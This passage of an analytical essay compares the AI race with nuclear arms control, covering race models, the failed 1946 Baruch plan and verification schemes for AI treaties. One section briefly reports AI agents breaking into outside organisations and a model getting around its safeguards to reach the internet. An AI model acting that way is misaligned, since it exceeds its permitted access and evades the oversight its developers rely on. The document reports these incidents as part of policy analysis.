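Less enmity makes the race safer, and fewer teams usually do too, which gives some support to the idea that concentrated expertise helps. More surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. When every team knows where it stands, the leader takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, *e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster, which is more risk than it would take if it didn't know how close its rival was.

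This seems to be an argument for secrecy only if the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. A team's chance of winning rises with its lead at a rate they call decisiveness. If decisiveness is 1, a lead of half a point gives a 62 percent chance of winning, and if it is 10, the same lead gives more than 99 percent. They find that the race is safer when both sides know each other's capability than when each knows only its own, unless decisiveness is so high that a small lead almost guarantees a win. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, and this usually outweighs the extra risks taken by rivals who learn that they are close.

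So the case for openness depends on how decisive a small lead in AI would be. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage in effect replies that speed itself is the danger, because companies under pressure already cut corners. Kreps's argument applies only to a race that is both fast and transparent, but companies have become less open as competition has grown.

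### When safety research backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), lets countries wait until the technology is better understood, which Armstrong and colleagues' model does not. Two countries gain knowledge at random over time. In each period, a country can use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. The winner scores 0, the loser scores −*e*, and a disaster lowers each country's score by 1. A country that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk, so it can do better by waiting.

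One result is that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In an example with enmity at 0.3, neither country ever uses its most powerful version if the chance of disaster each time is above about 20 percent, but both always use it if the chance is below about 17 percent. Research that cuts the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both countries to start using it, and the overall danger would rise. Further cuts would reduce the danger, because both countries would already be using the most powerful version every time.

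Safety research can lead rivals to take more risks, just as drivers who feel safer may speed up. This happens only when the research changes what rivals decide to do, so it does not make safety research harmful in general. If enmity is so high that both rivals would use the technology anyway, every safety improvement helps.

The other result is that whether a close race is more dangerous depends on the laggard's chance of winning and its fear of losing. A laggard with little hope of winning, or little fear of losing, will not cut corners until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. Hatz's summary, which warns about closely matched competitors, covers only this case. A laggard that dreads losing and has a decent chance of winning by cutting corners will do so at once. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is too far back to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating.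 It would be more cautious if it caught up, because it could then compete with a version it understood better.

China looks more like that runner than a hopeless one, since its best AI models are only months behind and its relations with the United States are poor. In this model, the present gap might be more dangerous than either parity or a much larger American lead. But Stafford and colleagues warn against using their result to justify helping one side. They prefer reducing enmity, which never increases the risk of disaster in their model.

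Experimental evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more but added to a player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

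The results did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People were no more careful when the limit was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Further analysis of the results from 338 participants showed that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this result was weaker and lost statistical significance in one version of the analysis. The setback hurt only the player who took the risks, whereas an AI disaster might hurt everyone, so the experiment is better evidence about imitation than about shared danger.

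### Three reasons to build a bomb

All these models treat a country as a single player with fixed values. In a well-known 1996 article, the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three explanations of why states build nuclear weapons, and only one of them is much like the game.

One explanation for why states build nuclear weapons is security. The United States feared a German bomb, the Soviet Union feared the American one, China feared both superpowers, India feared China and Pakistan feared India. This chain is persuasive, but it is almost too easy to construct in hindsight, because nearly every state has an enemy.

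India is a hard case for the security explanation. It did not test a bomb until May 1974, almost ten years after China, and a frightened government would have moved faster. Sagan's second explanation, domestic politics, fits the timing better. Indian nuclear scientists had lobbied for the test for years. Indira Gandhi approved it when her government was in trouble at home, and her popularity rose afterwards.

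His third explanation is prestige. In October 1946, the British foreign secretary Ernest Bevin told colleagues that Britain must have a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". His American counterpart, Byrnes, had just lectured him, and Bevin did not want a successor to go through the same thing. Britain also had security reasons, and it is impossible to say how much each motive contributed.

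The explanations call for different remedies. A promise of protection may satisfy a frightened government, but it does little for a laboratory that wants funding or a president who wants a triumph. So an arms control agreement that deals only with security can fail even if verification is excellent.

### Why South Africa gave its bombs up

South Africa built its six bombs in secret and is the only country to have given up nuclear weapons it made itself. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme soon after taking office in 1989. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but de Klerk told parliament about the bombs only in March 1993. International inspectors then checked the records against the remaining uranium.

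Security explains part of South Africa's decision to give up its nuclear weapons. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and neighbouring Namibia had become independent, so the bombs no longer had an obvious purpose. Domestic politics may explain as much. White rule was coming to an end, and many observers suspect that de Klerk's government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the African National Congress. The government also wanted to end the country's isolation, and giving up the bomb was a way to regain respect.

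South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons even though none of its neighbours had any or promised anything in return. In the game's terms, it was the lone builder and decided that restraint was worth more than sole possession. A change of government or circumstances can lead a state to this decision without any treaty.

It would be optimistic to expect a state or company to give up a frontier AI model as South Africa gave up its bombs. The bombs earned nothing and were hard to use, while a frontier model earns revenue. South Africa also had no neighbouring rival with nuclear weapons. It kept its enriched uranium, so even its decision to disarm was less final than it sounds.

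### Races that were not happening

A state or company can also be wrong about what its rival is doing. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on two such mistakes, starts with the fear of a German bomb. Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt in August 1939 warning of the danger, and many refugee scientists joined the American project because they believed Hitler might get there first. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale programme, which would have taken three or four years and used materials and workers needed for other weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein saying in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

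The essay argues that without this fear the bomb might have arrived as much as ten years later, after Stalin's death. That is speculation, and it is hard to blame the scientists for acting as they did. Suppose that, in the version of the game where building alone is worth 2, a German monopoly were worth −100 to the United States instead of 0. The United States should then have refrained from building only if it was more than 99 percent sure that Germany would refrain too. Fear of losing to an enemy like Hitler was enough to justify building the bomb, even for people who saw no benefit in owning it.

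Continuing the work once the facts were known is harder to excuse. By late 1944, Allied investigators in Europe had found good evidence that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned this, but almost everyone else stayed. By then the project had a huge workforce, and the bomb had a possible use against Japan.

Much the same thing happened with missiles. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred of these missiles by 1960 or 1961. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned them out like sausages. In 1961 a new American estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about 40 for the United States.

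The Kennedy administration kept building missiles anyway, and the United States eventually had more than 1,000. Correcting the overestimate of Soviet missiles removed the original reason for the programme, but the armed services, contractors and members of Congress who supported it remained. Better intelligence can prevent an unnecessary race from starting, but it may not stop one that already supports jobs and careers.

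For treaties, the most worrying case is a Soviet mistake about biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which didn't provide for inspections. The United States did refrain, but Soviet leaders assumed it would cheat, and partly for that reason they built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

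The essay picked cases that support its warning, but intelligence has also failed in the other direction. Some American officials expected the Soviet Union to need ten years to build an atomic bomb, and it took four. A government can't protect itself by always assuming that its rival is doing less than it fears, but information it can trust helps. Khrushchev's boasts show that a country may harm itself by exaggerating its own progress. AI companies that advertise how close they are to superintelligence could alarm a foreign government as his boasts alarmed the United States.

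### Profit and investors

Profit is a central motive for AI companies. Sagan's three explanations for why states build nuclear weapons do not include it, because nobody decided to build the weapons in order to sell them. An AI company that releases a better model gains customers, whose revenue helps to pay for the next model, while falling behind may lose it both customers and its best researchers.

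A company also bears only part of the harm it might do. If an AI system damages hospitals or power grids across a country, the developer can lose no more than everything it owns, and the rest of the loss falls on other people. An accident risk that would make a government hesitate may therefore not stop a company. This is less true of the worst disasters, which would also harm the company's owners.

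Recent evidence is mixed on the common assumption that investors push for speed. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Eleven days later it announced that it was delaying its next model, and the shares rose 16 percent that day. Investors did not panic at the delay, but the Chinese edition of the same article mentions two other possible reasons for the rise: a broker had recommended the shares, and Anthropic had joined a widely followed stock index.

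They may even have liked the delay. Each new model costs far more than the one before, and Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor argues that investors can more easily see how a company will profit if it isn't spending billions on an endless race. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, but fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his chips.

### What the companies did in 2026

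Since 2023, Anthropic's best-known safety promise had been to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough for its models. Its revised policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer commits it to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The prisoner's dilemma would lead us to expect this change, because a promise to refrain whatever others do is hard to keep.

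But over the summer both leading companies stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents' break-ins in July. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks after finding that its own models had broken into outside organisations. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said this pause hurt its competitive position.

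These pauses are evidence against the view that companies always race, although each followed an embarrassing failure. A company whose agents have just attacked someone has legal and commercial reasons to stop for a while. The pauses were also short, and the companies themselves decided when to resume.

On September 12 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for the whole industry to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The companies gave up little by saying so. But such statements can still be useful in the trust dilemma, because each company's choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

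Anthropic's November 30 announcement is a better test. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pre-training its next model until January at the earliest, and that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. The company also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow.

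The delay is at least six weeks, about a third of the four-month lag that Epoch measured between the best closed and open-weight models. Anthropic can therefore delay that long and stay ahead of most Chinese developers. OpenAI has no such lag, so Anthropic sacrifices more relative to it. But Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, which will make up for some of the lost time, so the net setback is less than six weeks. The episode shows that a leading company will accept a modest setback on its own, but not that any company would give up the lead.

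Neither company claims that voluntary restraint is enough. Amodei wants Congress to make the rules binding on everyone, and OpenAI wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones. This is a sensible response to a prisoner's dilemma, because a law changes the payoffs for all the players. It also suits companies that are already ahead. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of stirring up fear to obtain rules that would hold back its competitors. A company can want rules both to make restraint workable and to protect its lead, and outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart.

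Companies, unlike governments, face a legal obstacle to slowing down together, because a court may treat an agreement among competitors to produce less as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. American companies may therefore need permission from their government, which is also concerned about a race of its own.

### Washington and Beijing

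President Trump's position is close to the first version of the game. He has said that "whoever wins AI wins," and he sees no reason to slow down while the United States is ahead. If he values sole possession that highly, then by the arithmetic above only very reliable detection could make restraint attractive to him.

China's public statements are more cooperative, though its 2017 national plan set the goal of becoming the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In its AI governance initiative of October 2023, China called for international cooperation and opposed exclusive groups that hinder other countries' development of AI. In 2025 it proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. It did not propose a halt to training more capable models in any of these documents. Kluth writes that Beijing sees no way to ease off while it is slightly behind, but that is his interpretation.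 Chinese leaders may also think that the restraint Americans call for would keep them in second place.

Even people who want to slow down find it hard to ignore the other country. In January 2026, Semafor reported, Amodei wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He also supported controls on chip exports to China, which would make a pause less risky for the United States by lengthening its lead, but which look to Beijing like an attempt to win.

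The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which could raise each side's estimate of the chance that the other would refrain. Even in the version of the game where building alone is worth only 2, restraint makes sense only if that chance is above 50 percent, and so far neither side has much reason to think it is.

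## How the three features affected the 1946 plan to control atomic energy

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union began negotiating a treaty to eliminate them. The two governments distrusted each other, and more than three years of talks produced no agreement. Scarce expertise, secrecy and the fear of giving up an advantage all hindered the talks, though it is harder to say whether they could have succeeded without these obstacles.

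### From Bohr's appeal to Baruch's plan

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who advised the Manhattan Project, made the first proposal for joint control in 1944. He met Winston Churchill in May and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start discussions before anyone had a weapon to give up. His July memorandum called for a full exchange of scientific information and some guarantee of common security, but did not explain how inspection would work. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Roosevelt disliked disagreeing with people to their faces, so Bohr left believing he had made an impression. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the meeting had mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

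Within months of Hiroshima, this suspect idea became American policy. Many people expected atomic bombs to wipe out whole cities in the next war. They had just lived through one war and had founded the United Nations to prevent another, so radical proposals sounded less strange than usual. The atomic scientists were suddenly famous, and about 30 of them went to Washington in late 1945 to lobby. In December, the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created on January 24, 1946, without a dissenting vote.

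To prepare for the talks, the State Department appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, one of its senior officials. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led its technical advisers, and Oppenheimer did most of the drafting. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 argued that inspection alone would not work. If countries could legally run plants that make bomb material, inspectors would have to judge what each country meant to do with it. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and operate every dangerous plant. Any such plant run by a government would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. Countries could still run power reactors under licence.

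The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, other countries would still have some. The advisers estimated that government would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, which would give other countries time to respond, probably by going to war.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and on June 14 he presented a tougher version of it. He left more of the mining to private companies and demanded swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the UN Security Council. The report had left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch said it would stop, and dispose of those it had, only once the control system was working.

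Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. One committee would then organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would work out how to check compliance.

The two sides hardly moved after that. In December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was pointless without the Soviet Union. By May 1948 the commission had admitted it was deadlocked, and the talks ended in November 1949, soon after the first Soviet test.

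### What each side would have given up, and when

The hardest question was who would take a risk first. This is a simplified version of the American order, since neither the report nor Baruch gave dates:

| Step | The Soviet Union gives up | The United States gives up | If the plan collapses here |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority surveys the world's uranium | The secrecy of its mines, and perhaps of its plants | Some scientific information | The US keeps its bombs and knows more about where to drop them |
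| The authority takes over mines and plants | Its own bomb programme | Control of its plants, and its knowledge of how to run them | The US keeps its bombs, and most of the plants are still on American soil |
| The US disposes of its bombs | Nothing new | The only bombs in the world | The Soviet Union has the larger army |

In July 1946 Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out the problem with the survey to the president. He said the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. The United States was asking it to reveal both before deciding whether to continue. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans could keep making bombs for most of the process.

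There was also a serious reason for the American order. The US armed forces were sending millions of soldiers home, while the Soviet Union kept a large army in Europe. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, explains that the presidential science adviser Vannevar Bush warned that giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviet Union stronger. Lilienthal's group had not wanted to write stages into the report, because they thought it was bad tactics to begin by showing distrust. They gave in partly because someone else would have written the section if they had refused.

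Under the sequence Gromyko proposed, the United States would have destroyed its bombs in return for a promise. If the talks had then collapsed, it would have had no bombs and no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building some. Soviet negotiators admitted that a second agreement, on control, might never follow the first. They later offered periodic inspections of declared sites, which would have done almost nothing to find a hidden plant.

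The United States would have given up less under Gromyko's plan than it seemed, though. It had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946, and it would have kept its experts and the uranium and plutonium from the bombs. It could therefore probably have built new bombs before the Soviet Union built its first. But it would have had to notice that the Soviet Union was cheating, and without inspectors it might not have.

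Smaller steps might have reduced these risks, but they could not have made the exchange equal, because the United States could rebuild a bomb it had destroyed, while the Soviet Union could not hide a mine again once foreigners had mapped it. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each government feared that the order of steps the other proposed would leave it holding back while its rival built bombs.

The negotiators spent much of their time on the veto. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without asking the Security Council. But it was important to the Soviet Union, which expected to be outvoted in the UN, and the United States had itself insisted on having a veto in 1945. In 1947 the Soviet Union suggested that the control agency could decide some matters by majority vote. Baruch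 had already resigned by then, but Wu thinks his stubbornness may have lost the United States a chance to bargain.

### The expected twenty-year lead

From November 1945, General Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. He thought it lacked good uranium, precision industry and skilled engineers, and compared it to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile. Bush and James Conant, another science adviser, had estimated in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which was almost exactly right.

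The worse estimate won partly because Groves controlled the evidence. His confidence depended on a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore, which he could not describe to most of the people he was trying to persuade. Secrecy rules also kept Bush, Conant and Szilard from arguing their side properly. A simple comparison of the bomb's cost with the size of the Soviet economy might have helped. The researcher Carl Shulman has calculated that the Soviet Union's yearly output after the war was about 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, so Stalin could afford a copy if he wanted one badly enough.

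Supporters of control made the same mistake about uranium. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory, explains that people thought usable ore was rare. The richest known mine, Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo, produced ore that was typically 65 percent uranium. If there were only a few such mines, an international authority could own them all. By the 1950s geologists had found much more uranium than anyone expected, and this part of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan was no longer practical. The IAEA, founded in 1957, owns no mines.

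The experts also put too much faith in denaturing. Oppenheimer hoped to make reactor fuel useless for bombs by mixing it with another form of the same element, which no chemical process could remove. Countries could then safely have the fuel. The report admitted that a skilled country might undo this but still relied heavily on the idea, and other scientists soon objected. Most of the officials on the committee had learned their nuclear physics from Oppenheimer, so they were in a poor position to challenge him.

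Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to one that required large concessions, partly because they wrongly expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. But a better forecast would not necessarily have led to a treaty. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and so did the philosopher Bertrand Russell, according to someone who heard him speak. Zaidi and Dafoe think a more alarming estimate of Soviet progress, along with better intelligence on where the Soviet nuclear plants were, would have made such an attack more likely.

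### What the negotiators and the public did not know

Secrecy kept American officials from knowing what they were being asked to give up. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, many times the handful that existed. Truman did not know how many there were, and he was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947. A president who overestimates his arsenal will demand more in return for giving it up.

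The delegates at the UN had even less information. Their scientific committee reported in October 1946 that it saw no technical reason why control should be impossible. Most of its information came from two American documents, the Smyth Report and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and the Soviet member called the conclusion "hypothetical and conditional" because the facts were incomplete. His objection was reasonable, though his own government was revealing nothing about its programme. Wu suspects that the Soviet negotiators may not have known how far that programme had progressed either.

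The American public believed in an "atomic secret", a single piece of knowledge that would let anyone who stole it build a bomb. Scientists kept explaining, with little success, that the basic physics was already public and that the difficulty lay in industry and engineering. In September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret, although 90 percent thought the United States could not keep it for long. The public also supported a promise not to use atomic bombs much more than the international control needed to enforce it. In October, 67 percent wanted the major powers to agree never to use the bombs, but only 17 percent wanted the Security Council to control them.

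In February 1946, newspapers reported that Soviet spies had been stealing atomic information in Canada and the United States. Groves may have been the source of the story. Support for international control fell, and even some of the scientists became more cautious. That summer, during the UN talks, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which forbade sharing industrial nuclear information until international safeguards were in place. The scientists had spent much of the year fighting over that law, which left them less time to examine the American plan for the UN.

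### An equal ban with unequal effects

Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. Most American officials agreed. As its army shrank, the United States was relying more on the bomb to defend Western Europe, even while offering to give it up.

The Soviet Union could not accept a freeze on its own programme either. Even if both countries had obeyed the ban, only one would have known how to make a bomb. American engineers had built the plants and tested the weapon, and they would have kept that experience after the bombs were gone. Soviet engineers would have had stolen documents and an unfinished reactor. If the treaty had ever broken down, the United States would have started the new race far ahead.

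The only ways to avoid this were to share the knowledge or to let the Soviet Union catch up before the freeze began. Few members of Congress would have voted to let it catch up. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed sharing the knowledge through the authority, but only in stages.

### Why the talks failed

Critics of the American plan blame its design. Summerscales reports that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report but immediately rejected Baruch's version. He quotes Oppenheimer, who called it "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" and thought American leaders should have dealt directly with Soviet leaders. Wu adds that the Americans worked hard to make control effective but gave little thought to whether the Soviet Union would accept it. Baruch certainly made agreement less likely. But the Acheson-Lilienthal Report also began with a uranium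 survey and left the American bombs until last, so his changes alone probably did not prevent agreement.

Others blame Stalin, and evidence from Soviet archives has strengthened their case. When Wu wrote in 1972, outsiders could only guess at Stalin's reasons. Historians now know that Stalin set up a high-level committee to build the bomb on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. On January 25, 1946, the day after the UN created its commission, he told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, to work on a large scale and not to look for cheaper methods. Kurchatov's first reactor started up on December 25, less than a week before the commission voted. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians who have studied Soviet sources doubt that Moscow ever expected the Americans to accept Gromyko's plan. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned in 1946 that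 any international authority would really be an American one.

These documents are good evidence of what Stalin ordered, but weaker evidence of what he would have accepted, because nobody offered him a deal in which the United States took the first large risk. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. This is a later recollection, but it suggests that Stalin's determination came partly from what he expected the Americans to do.

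A third explanation is that the Cold War made any agreement impossible. While Lilienthal's group was writing, the spy scandal broke, Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the deadline for leaving, and the diplomat George Kennan sent a long telegram from Moscow arguing against cooperation. By the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had lost any hope of an agreement and was negotiating mainly to put the blame on Moscow. Some historians think the United States might have got Stalin to accept foreign inspectors by recognising his control of Eastern Europe. But he already controlled the region, so it is hard to see why he would have made that concession.

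Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several of these causes would each have been enough. They think better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. That would have required a much bigger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough balance of military power between the two countries.

That argument is convincing for the second half of 1946 but less so for 1944, because the causes were not independent. Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority only after Hiroshima, and American secrecy added to his mistrust. When Bohr made his appeal in 1944, the Soviet project was small and the United States had no bombs to surrender. However, Stalin's spies were already at work, and there is no sign that he would have chosen openness. The advantage was also not yet fixed, but almost nobody outside the project knew there was anything to negotiate about.

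### What 1946 can teach about AI

Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian, asked in Summerscales's article, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" Taken literally, the comparison is not encouraging, because Stalin had already ordered his bomb by then. It is also inexact, because only the United States had the bomb in September 1945, whereas both the United States and China now have advanced AI, with a gap of months between them. The United States had also already used the bomb on two cities, and AI has not caused comparable destruction.

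The United States and China are much closer to parity in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons in 1946, which should make a bargain easier to design. If both countries stopped at the same time, neither would be left without the basic skills, as the Soviet Union would have been under the 1946 plan. Zaidi and Dafoe list military parity among the circumstances that might have saved that plan.

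Support for international control of AI is harder to build because AI has not caused a visible disaster. People could see photographs of Hiroshima, while the gravest dangers of AI are still mostly predictions. An AI catastrophe might change that, but it would not necessarily bring governments together, since Hiroshima convinced Stalin that he needed a bomb even as it persuaded many Americans that the world needed international control.

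The lesson about sequence applies more directly to AI. Inspectors will still know how a model was trained after a company restarts a paused training run. A country that offers inspection in exchange for a pause may therefore be making a permanent concession in return for a temporary one, as the Soviet Union would have done with its mines. Negotiators should also be wary of forecasts of a long lead, especially from people who control the evidence and want to keep building, as Groves did in 1946 and the heads of AI companies do now.

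The 1946 plan's failure is weak evidence about whether AI agreements can work. If Stalin's determination was enough to defeat the plan, it would have failed however sound the idea of international control was. The negotiators also did not have to deal with private companies that had already sold the technology to millions of customers. There was no nuclear power industry yet, so nobody learned whether businesses would have tolerated an authority that owned their most valuable equipment.

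## Choosing among control proposals for AI

After the 1946 plan failed, governments brought nuclear weapons under partial control one measure at a time. They began inspecting civilian plants, made a bargain with countries that had no bomb, and eventually limited their own arsenals. Most of these measures now have a proposed counterpart for AI, and so does nuclear deterrence.

Three questions help to compare the proposals. Does the proposal include everyone who can build the technology? Can it detect hidden work without exposing secrets that the parties refuse to share? Does it reduce what a party would gain by cheating? The last two are connected, because when there is less to gain from cheating, less reliable detection is enough to deter it.

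### Inspectors who count

IAEA safeguards work like an audit. A country declares the amount and location of its nuclear material. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and check that each plant matches its declared layout. They take the opening stock, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what is there.

The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount someone might need for a first bomb. For highly enriched uranium, that means 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235, and inspectors aim to detect its loss within about a month. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. But a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent could be off by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs by the agency's standard. Seals and cameras partly make up for this.

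Baker finds in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the older safeguards concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed secret ones. These were the worst failures, and they had little to do with measurement. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. After its defeat in 1991, inspectors learned that some of the secret work had gone on at a site they regularly visited. States responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Inspectors also follow up tips from national intelligence agencies.

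Baker reports that this stronger system has had no known major failure. But countries choose whether to accept the protocol, and those most likely to cheat tend not to. North Korea never accepted it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Detection also doesn't guarantee that a country will stop. In 1992, inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, but it still tested a bomb in 2006.

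An AI agency would also need access that the IAEA lacks. The IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty can keep their weapons plants closed to it, and it has never inspected American or Chinese nuclear weapons. An AI agency that exempted the leading countries would miss nearly all frontier development, so the United States and China would have to accept inspections of their AI work.

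### How many chips to look for

The nearest thing to a significant quantity in AI is the number of chips that a dangerous training run needs. Suppose governments want to detect any run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, seven or eight times the estimated compute for GPT-5. Assume that each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the number of chips is

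5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000

At 700 watts each, the chips draw about 100 megawatts, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes, and cooling adds to that. A developer can't easily hide such a data centre from satellites, and an inspector visiting monthly would come about three times during the run.

If better algorithms tripled efficiency every year, the same work would take a ninth of the operations after two years. The developer would then need only about 16,000 chips and 11 megawatts, which many commercial data centres could supply. It could also use fewer chips for longer. The roughly 5,000 chips in the smuggling case of December 2025 would take almost eight years to complete the original run, but less than 11 months to complete the efficient one.

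Bomb designers also learned to use less material. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and later designs need far less. But the physics of fission sets a minimum, while nobody has found a minimum amount of compute for AI. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering a treaty limit on compute, and each reduction would bring more data centres and companies under inspection.

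Even then, the limit would not cover gains from post-training or from using more compute to run a model, so a country could keep every training run below the limit and still build a system its rivals fear.

### Seeing enough without seeing everything

An inspector can learn what a country could do by counting its chips, but finding out what it is doing requires closer access, which may expose other secrets. This trade-off helped defeat Cold War efforts to limit anti-satellite weapons, which can look much like civilian equipment such as a net for clearing debris. Data centres pose the same problem because one building may hold a company's next product, its customers' files and military work.

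Nuclear inspectors could sometimes check a missile by measuring only one thing, without taking it apart. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by detecting neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI, because researchers can't yet examine a model's internal workings and produce evidence of future harm that experts everywhere would accept.

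Baker is more hopeful about the narrower task of checking whether particular chips took part in a forbidden training run. He builds on a scheme by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which each chip occasionally stores a trace of the model it is training. The developer keeps a record of its training runs, and inspectors check that the traces on a sample of chips match it. A secret run would leave traces that match nothing in the record.

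The sample can be small. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 16,000 of them, or 1.6 percent, for a forbidden run. If inspectors pick *n* chips at random, the probability of finding at least one of the 16,000 is about 1 − 0.984ⁿ, which is 96 percent for 200 chips. If the run used 145,000 chips, a sample of 20 would give about the same probability. This assumes that nobody can tamper with the traces, and sampling declared chips can't detect a run on undeclared ones.

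Baker argues that with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty would be no harder than the verification states have already managed for nuclear weapons. Nearly all states disclose where their civilian nuclear plants are, and Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. He roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. But the preparation is substantial. Engineers have to make the chip mechanisms secure and affordable, and governments have to set up a limited inspection system that they can expand quickly. Baker also assumes that consumer chips won't offer a way around the rules.

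### A bargain between haves and have-nots

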